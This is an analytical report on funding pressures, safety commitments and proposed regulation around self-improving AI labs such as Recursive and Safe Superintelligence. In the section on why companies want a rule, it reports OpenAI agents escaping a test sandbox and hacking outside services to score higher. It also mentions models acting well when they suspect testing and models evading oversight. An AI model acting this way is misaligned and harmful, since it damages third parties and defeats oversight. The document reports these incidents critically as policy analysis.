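In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune describes losing sleep over the risks for more than a decade. Clune accepts that open-ended algorithms, which keep producing new things without a fixed end point, carry special risks because they are creative and can surprise their makers. Clune's reasons for continuing are that superintelligence could cure diseases and end poverty, that someone will build self-improving AI anyway, and that the same methods can make AI safer.

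The last reason has the most evidence. Rainbow Teaming, which Clune cites, automatically generates many different prompts meant to make a model misbehave, so that developers can find its weaknesses and patch them. Tim Rocktäschel, another founder, worked on the method. It helps with failures that a prompt can bring out, but would probably help less with an AI that behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

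The argument from inevitability is weaker. Even if someone will certainly build self-improving AI, the date and the number of companies racing to build it still matter. In the racing model, an extra team usually makes the outcome more dangerous, even when its members mean well. A careful person who joins improves the odds only if the added care outweighs the added speed. Clune doesn't try to estimate either, and doing so would be very hard.

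Clune promises that Recursive will put safety and alignment (making an AI's behaviour match what people want from it) first, and will expand that work as needed while the technology grows more powerful. The promise does not include a level of ability at which the company would stop, or an outsider who would check.

### Safe Superintelligence: one product, no deadline

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's shift toward products after ChatGPT reportedly left Sutskever's team with fewer resources to study the risks of advanced AI.

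Safe Superintelligence promised "one goal and one product" in its founding statement, and said its business model would insulate safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure so that it could "scale in peace". Fortune (2024) noted that it was unclear how the company would pay its bills or reward its investors.

Investors put in $1 billion by September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion, and about $2 billion months later, in 2025, at a valuation of $30 billion. The company then had about 20 employees, nothing on sale, and almost no published work. It discouraged employees from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles and made job candidates leave their phones in a cage that blocks signals.

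In July 2025, Safe Superintelligence announced in *Updates* (2025) that Gross had left and Sutskever was now chief executive. Despite rumours that others wanted to buy the company, it said it wanted to see its work through. Sutskever wrote, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do." By not selling, he has so far avoided the position DeepMind's founders were in under Google.

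SSI had softened its promise of a single product by November 2025, when Sutskever gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, SSI was considering a product after all, partly to have the product exist and partly because superintelligence might take a long time. Marketing AI Institute quotes Sutskever as saying that even in "the straight shot scenario" there would be a gradual release.

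Sutskever may well be right about gradual release, for the reasons OpenAI gives. But if his company needs to learn from releases, keeping everything private until the end was less safe than its founding statement implied. The worry about long timelines is probably more about money, since a company with enough money could wait.

### The Nvidia deal

In July 2026 Nvidia invested in SSI and agreed to give the company access to Nvidia's next generation of chips. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) put the stake at $5 billion, which would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion. The deal will increase SSI's computing power tenfold, according to the announcement from NVIDIA (2026). Sutskever had told investors a year earlier that the company had what it needed, but he now said that it had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

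SSI is the best-funded test of the idea that a small group could find a much cheaper way to build a mind. When the deal was announced, Sutskever said SSI's research concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. According to Marketing AI Institute, the company aims to build a model that learns new tasks quickly, as a person does, without billions of examples. Even if SSI has found part of such a method, it wants ten times as many chips, so a lab with a secret method may still need a giant data centre.

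It is less clear that SSI is building a seed AI. The model the public knows about would keep learning from its work after release. Sutskever described superintelligence as something that goes out and learns to do various jobs, not as a finished mind. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is weak self-improvement unless the model learns to design its own successor. But a very able learner could presumably pick up AI research too.

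Constant learning also makes safety testing harder. In Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), an adviser said that such learning might change the model's nature in unexpected ways, and that nothing proves Sutskever's approach is more secure. OpenAI's method of predicting behaviour before release assumes that people will use the same model researchers tested. A model that changes with every user would need continual testing.

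The same article, from late August, reported rumours that a first model was days away and that investors were pressing for a product. No release seems to have followed. In August the forecasting company FutureSearch gave an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026, and a 42% chance that it would still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

### The two companies compared

| | Recursive | Safe Superintelligence |
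| --- | --- | --- |
| Money raised | $650 million | About $8 billion |
| Staff | About 25 in 2026 | About 20 in 2025 |
| Product planned | Consumer products within "quarters", then automated science | Safe superintelligence, perhaps with something earlier |
| What improves itself | A research system meant to rewrite its own code | A model that keeps learning from use |
| Published safety commitments | Prioritise safety, and do more as the AI grows more powerful | Keep safety "always" ahead of capability |
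| Public evidence | Three benchmark results, with material from the runs | None by August 2026 |

Neither SSI nor Recursive included a measurement in its safety commitment, so outsiders couldn't tell if either company broke it. SSI promises to keep safety ahead while advancing capabilities as fast as possible, but it doesn't define "ahead". Anthropic's 2023 pledge was much more specific, so outsiders could see when the company weakened it in 2026.

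### What the large laboratories say about their own work

Companies that sell models also claim progress on self-improvement, and did so often in 2026. In June, Anthropic warned that AI might soon advance itself without human involvement, earlier than people expected (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the sudden popularity of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) on social media to Anthropic's figures on its own software engineering. OpenAI says it sees early signs of RSI in current systems, but it gave no evidence, according to gentic.news' *OpenAI Signals Recursive Self-Improvement Is Emerging Now*, an AI-written summary.

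*A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, TIME, 14 October 2026) describes a report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working to build the technology they warn about. The companies are fairly open about their goal but much less so about how close they are to it.

Google DeepMind's position is the hardest to interpret. In *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, Faridi (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that the laboratory's latest gains, faster releases and improved competitive standing were partly due to progress in RSI. But the company's measurements, described earlier, showed no meaningful overall speed-up.

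Both can be true if RSI means only that AI systems help improve later versions of themselves, as Faridi explains the term. An AI that writes most of a company's code does help, whether or not the company's research has sped up. Under Socher's definition, neither Google's work nor the work METR saw at Anthropic, where people still controlled the process, would count as RSI.

Companies' public statements can overstate or understate their progress. Kavukcuoglu's comment claimed more than Google's measurements supported, while the public version of Anthropic's August risk report made the company's speed-up sound smaller than the private version did. A company may want to sound advanced to investors and unthreatening to regulators, so these statements are poor evidence without an outside check such as METR's.

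What Anthropic does with its products may be more informative. Anthropic disclosed in its published description of the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it had limited Claude's usefulness for requests about developing frontier AI, because recent models could speed up their own development. In June, Willison (2026) drew attention to this passage and to a post by Jonathon Ready, who complained in the title that customers will never know if Claude stops helping them.

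This is a new way to sell a precursor technology, in which the seller withholds the part that matters most for self-improvement. Withholding that part should make a coding agent less useful to rivals, though some AI research looks just like other programming. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison, objected that Anthropic's own staff could still use the full model, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Howard opposes slowing self-improvement and wants it open to everyone, but argued that a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should make sure it can't use the model this way itself. This seems right as a point about consistency, although limits on customers still reduce the number of companies that have to be careful.

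The limits could matter a good deal to neolabs. Recursive's system uses existing language models, and a small laboratory that rents its models from a larger competitor depends on that competitor's permission.

### Does patient money remove the pressure?

SSI has had years of funding in advance, which Goertzel wished for at Webmind. It has gone more than two years without a product and has not had to sell itself. Its staff has stayed very small, so few of them can work in sales. Over that period, its investors' patience seems to have worked as the founders hoped.

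The pressure later returned, however. Within eighteen months Sutskever was considering a product, and within about two years investors were reportedly asking for one. The summary of the Patel interview includes the joke that a company without a product is safe because investors can't judge it on revenue it doesn't have. There is some truth in this, since a first product would give SSI's investors revenue to compare with its $30 billion valuation, and that revenue would almost certainly look small.

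Recursive never promised to delay selling products. NDTV's *When AI Builds AI* reports that Socher rejects the neolab label and said at the launch that consumer products would arrive within quarters. Until then, benchmark records stand in for revenue as evidence of progress. Amazon's announcement of the computing contract, *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026), cites the June results as proof that the system outperforms years of human work.

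Pressure to set benchmark records may be worse for safety than pressure to sell products. Customers want reliable products, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of faults that customers would have noticed. Investors in self-improving AI want to see the system improve itself. Recursive has a strong reason to catch an AI that cheats on its benchmarks, because cheating makes the results worthless. But it has no such reason to spend months on a danger that would appear only in a much more capable system, and it has no customers who would complain about that danger.

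Chip and cloud companies can profit from selling to the laboratories they invest in. Nvidia owns part of SSI and part of Recursive, and it sells the chips that such laboratories use, so some of the money it invests may come back as sales. Kahn noticed the same arrangement between Microsoft and OpenAI in 2019. These suppliers are more patient than most investors because they don't need a laboratory to launch anything by a certain date. But they earn more when it runs more experiments, so they would lose sales in a pause.

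Large computing contracts can also bring back the deadlines that patient investors had removed. Recursive agreed to pay $410 million before it had a product, and Socher expects its demand for computing to grow. If it needs a larger contract in a year or two, it will have to show investors enough progress to justify it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. Investors who believe this have little reason to be patient, because a laboratory that reaches that point late may be worth nothing.

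Private investors also see research that the public doesn't. Nvidia said it invested in SSI after getting "rare access" to the company's closely guarded research, which it was evaluating as a potential investor. Nobody has announced a comparable review by people responsible for assessing the research's safety.

Sutskever, SSI's chief executive, does not seem to think that good investors are enough. Clark lists him and Anthropic's chief executive among the signers of a 2026 statement asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. Both leaders sought outside help, although Anthropic has enormous bills to pay and SSI has hardly any customers to please.

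## Which funding arrangements or rules could reduce the pressure?

Safe Superintelligence's investors were patient for about two years. Yudkowsky's own institute tried to do without investors altogether.

### Living on donations

The Singularity Institute began accepting donations in April 2001, nine months after its founding, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute's official purpose was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. The sums were small. In the winter of 2005–06, the investor Peter Thiel matched other donors' gifts up to a total of $100,000.

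The best account of its finances is from early 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities, published notes of an interview with the staff. The institute spent about $500,000 a year. It had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, and visiting fellows got room and board, in some cases with another $1,500 a month. The staff thought that building the AI could cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team and groundwork. The institute could afford theory, conference papers and recruiting, but not the AI it was founded to build.

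Donations removed the pressure to ship something. The institute had no customers to answer to when it canceled its programming language Flare in 2003, after Yudkowsky decided it was the wrong problem to work on. But one man supplied between a third and half of its income, and donors want evidence too. Karnofsky said he saw little he would call impressive. He suggested selling harmless inventions, such as speech recognition or translation programs, which would bring in money and prestige and test the staff against something other than their own intuitions. The institute disagreed, because anything generally useful for building AGI might help someone build an unsafe AGI first.

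Karnofsky's advice was reasonable in 2011, but translation turned out to be less harmless than it looked. The transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all of today's language models, came from a 2017 Google paper on machine translation. The institute probably wouldn't have invented the transformer, but the example shows how hard it is to pick a harmless product in advance.

The foundation Open Philanthropy later gave the institute larger grants of $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and, in 2020, $7.7 million over two years. The last grant came to $3.85 million a year, about what the staff had once expected the whole AI project to cost. By then Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI, which had started on donations and found them too small. Donations can still pay for research that doesn't need frontier models, and they let the institute keep much of its work private from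 2018.

### One investor, several teams

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, criticised the institute's approach in a 2009 blog post. As Legg understood it, the institute thought AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated effort, aiming at a provably correct design, could produce anything safe. Legg thought that betting on a single, heavily constrained team would almost certainly fail. He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm for AGI. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making that design as safe as possible.

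In the racing model, a common owner brings enmity close to zero, because no team loses much if another team in the same portfolio wins. The leader can then take every precaution. But a team that expects to lose its funding if it makes no progress still has a reason to hurry, unless the owner also judges its safety work. Rivals outside the portfolio are as dangerous as before. The main safety effort would also start only after the leading team had sped up, which would leave very little time if software then doubled every few weeks.

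Nobody seems to have built Legg's parent organisation. The individual who came closest was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had donated to the Singularity Institute by 2011. He invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. But a minority stake in each of two companies does not make them cooperate, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now compete. Google was in a better position to try the idea because it owned two leading AI laboratories for nine years, but it merged them when OpenAI pulled ahead.

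### Limits on what investors can demand

A cap on profits screens out investors who are betting on a tiny chance of owning everything. At Recursive's price, a hopeful investor could accept a chance of success of about 1 in 2,150. If the company could never return more than 100 times the investment, as in the first round of OpenAI's capped company, the chance would have to be at least 1 in 100.

A cap on returns does not change investors' incentives until they reach it. Under a 100-fold cap, an investor who has put in $1 billion still wants the company to race until it has paid out $100 billion. A cap also drives away some of the investors it is meant to restrain, which is why OpenAI dropped its cap in 2025.

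A public benefit corporation gives its directors legal room to be careful, because a shareholder can't easily win a case by showing that caution cost money. But the law doesn't require them to be careful. In Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic registered, only shareholders can sue directors for balancing profit and public benefit badly, and people whom a careless release might hurt cannot. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation both when it promised to pause and when it dropped that promise.

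Outside trustees who choose directors without owning shares reduce investors' voting power. They can't do anything about rivals, bills or staff who might leave. In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board gave in to employees despite having full legal control. These legal forms also don't change a company's contracts. Trustees could order a pause much more easily if the company's cloud contracts let it suspend payments, but Anthropic can't cancel most of its deals.

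### One publicly funded project

If governments paid for a single project, it would not need to sell precursors and would have no competitors. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, shows that many countries can fund expensive research together for decades without relying on customers.

A public project, which so far has only been proposed, would cost far more. CERN spends roughly $1.5 billion a year, and Anthropic's cloud contracts alone cost on average at least 30 times as much. Governments spend more than that on weapons, so they could find the money, but they would want results before the next budget or election. Unless the same governments stopped private companies from continuing and every capable country joined, the project would add another team to the race instead of ending it. Legg's objection also applies, because if a single project had a bad design, there would be no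 alternative to switch to.

### Why companies want a rule

Each remedy discussed so far applies to one company at a time, and a company that slows down alone may lose to its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would prefer that neither did.

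Axios reported on it after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into Hugging Face and Modal Labs to score higher on a security test. Altman said OpenAI had paused training its own models as a result.

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the statement that Sutskever and Amodei signed. They asked for US help with the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* defends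 starting early because companies and governments that have not prepared will coordinate badly or not at all.

The letter did not reduce the pressure by itself, but it addressed the right obstacle. A company can agree to go slowly only if it can check that its rivals are doing the same.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for outside evaluators, partly to make such checks possible. Amodei added that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals may agree on.

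The White House answered on 29 September with a voluntary accord. Companies that signed it promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board oversight committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed, while Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and none of its four measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

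### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements, summarised in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026). Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Models would undergo independent tests, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

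Of these measures, only the waiting period directly targets seed AI. If it applied to every company, none would need to fear that a rival had started using its new model on the first day. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it may get longer.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought a 14-day wait was absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he made what he considered the optimistic assumption that a runaway process would take six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days for six waits of 60 to 90 days.

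The real delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research. During a 90-day wait, the old model then does 45 days' worth of the new model's work, so the company loses only 45 days. Over six generations, the 14-day rule would delay the company by 42 days and the longer one by 180 to 270 days. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Even six 90-day waits would add up to a year's delay only if each model made research about three times as fast as the one before.

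The best argument for this kind of rule is that it slows research only a little while self-improvement is weak and more as it gets stronger, without anyone having to predict when that will happen. By the same arithmetic, a 90-day wait would set research back about eight days if a new model made research only 10% faster, and 81 days if it made research ten times faster.

Anthropic's version covers only research on the abilities of future models, so the company can sell a new model during the wait. Because sales continue, the rule does nothing to reduce the pressure from cloud bills or investors. It also leaves a gap for precursor technologies, because a customer who buys the model on the first day could use it for AI research while its maker is still waiting, unless the law also covered that customer.

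Checking compliance would also be hard. Anthropic said in September that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Someone would have to separate this work from safety research, which is difficult because the same agents can do both in the same code. Evaluators inside the companies are the obvious people to do it, but Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that they have not received the full access companies promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

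### The bill leaked in October

Six weeks before that essay, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The main competing bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to stop the model. No other agency could halt a model's development or internal use.

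| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's November outline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who evaluates | Organisations with a government licence | Organisations that register, with no licence | Independent testers, and evaluators inside the company |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The government |
| State laws on frontier AI | Federal law overrides them | Federal law overrides them, and states may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | States may mostly go further |

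Under Anthropic’s draft AI bill, companies would pay their own evaluators, provided that the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expected auditors to compete to offer the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest price. If Bullock is right, the bill would move the commercial pressure from the laboratory to its auditor. Hashim also objects that the bill would require the judge to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, but not the harm of letting the model go ahead. He credits the draft with good security rules and with ways of handling the risks of automated AI research.

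Bullock still called the draft "pretty reasonable". According to Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, someone who cares about safety might want a judge involved because a president could use emergency shutdown powers against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to fear this, since the Pentagon had banned it in February, and in June the government made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

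Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft bill as a translation of the company's existing proposals that left out newer ideas, such as pacing. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him promising to rewrite the part on state laws. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a floor that states could build on. Bullock liked Amodei's essay but pointed out that Anthropic had so far promoted only one federal bill, which contained almost none of these ideas. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws, which Anthropic could disprove by publicly backing one.

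### Too heavy for small firms, or too light for large ones

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell one family of models, and that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports his argument and a reply from safety advocates, who worry about small models because anyone can download and alter them.

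Trump made almost the opposite complaint in September, writing that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Each complaint could be right about a different kind of rule, because paperwork favours large companies, while a power to halt a model hurts whichever company has the most to lose.

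Lawmakers can exempt small firms. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act put binding duties only on companies that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). This meets much of Sacks's objection, but it would also exempt Recursive and Safe Superintelligence, whose revenue is far lower. A threshold based on computing power, or on how much research a company hands over to AI, would fit the danger better than one based on revenue.

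Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that Amodei's waiting periods were "too fast" and would still let the industry come dangerously close to full self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that approving models one by one must fail because nobody knows how to reliably predict what a model might do later. Companies, they said, would continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until Congress has passed comprehensive rules.

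Westover and Sheffield's objection is strong against approvals, because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. It is weaker against a fixed wait, which applies whether or not anyone has found a fault. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not get powerful AI first, AI will do great good, and people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what other countries do, so Mowshowitz asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every country joined. Amodei doesn't answer this in his essay.

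### Laws now in force

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. According to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026), the federal steps of June 2026 mostly concerned how people use AI and left its construction to developers. An executive order asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier version reportedly had a 90-day window, which the White House shelved after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it. Access before release would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

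California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own frontier models. Developers that earn more than $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, such as a model getting around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

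The law gives officials no power to stop a project, and companies can treat it as a formality. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and keeps another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for itself. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has enacted one too. The leaked draft would have replaced state rules on publishing risks, outside audits and reporting serious incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

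Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks to society at large, including risks that arise during development. But the Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. A company that uses a model only to build the next one may therefore escape these duties until it sells something, though lawyers disagree about how far the exemption goes.

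Neither the California law nor the EU Act limits how soon a company may use a new model to build its successor. A federal limit would depend on the Congress that meets in January, which Democrats will control. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Voting together, Democrats would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 40 Republicans in the House.

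Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), so a speed limit would probably need those larger numbers. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could get them at today's level of concern. He sees better prospects for measures that both parties already like, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft before they train stronger ones. This requirement would slow companies down a little, whatever their investors wanted.
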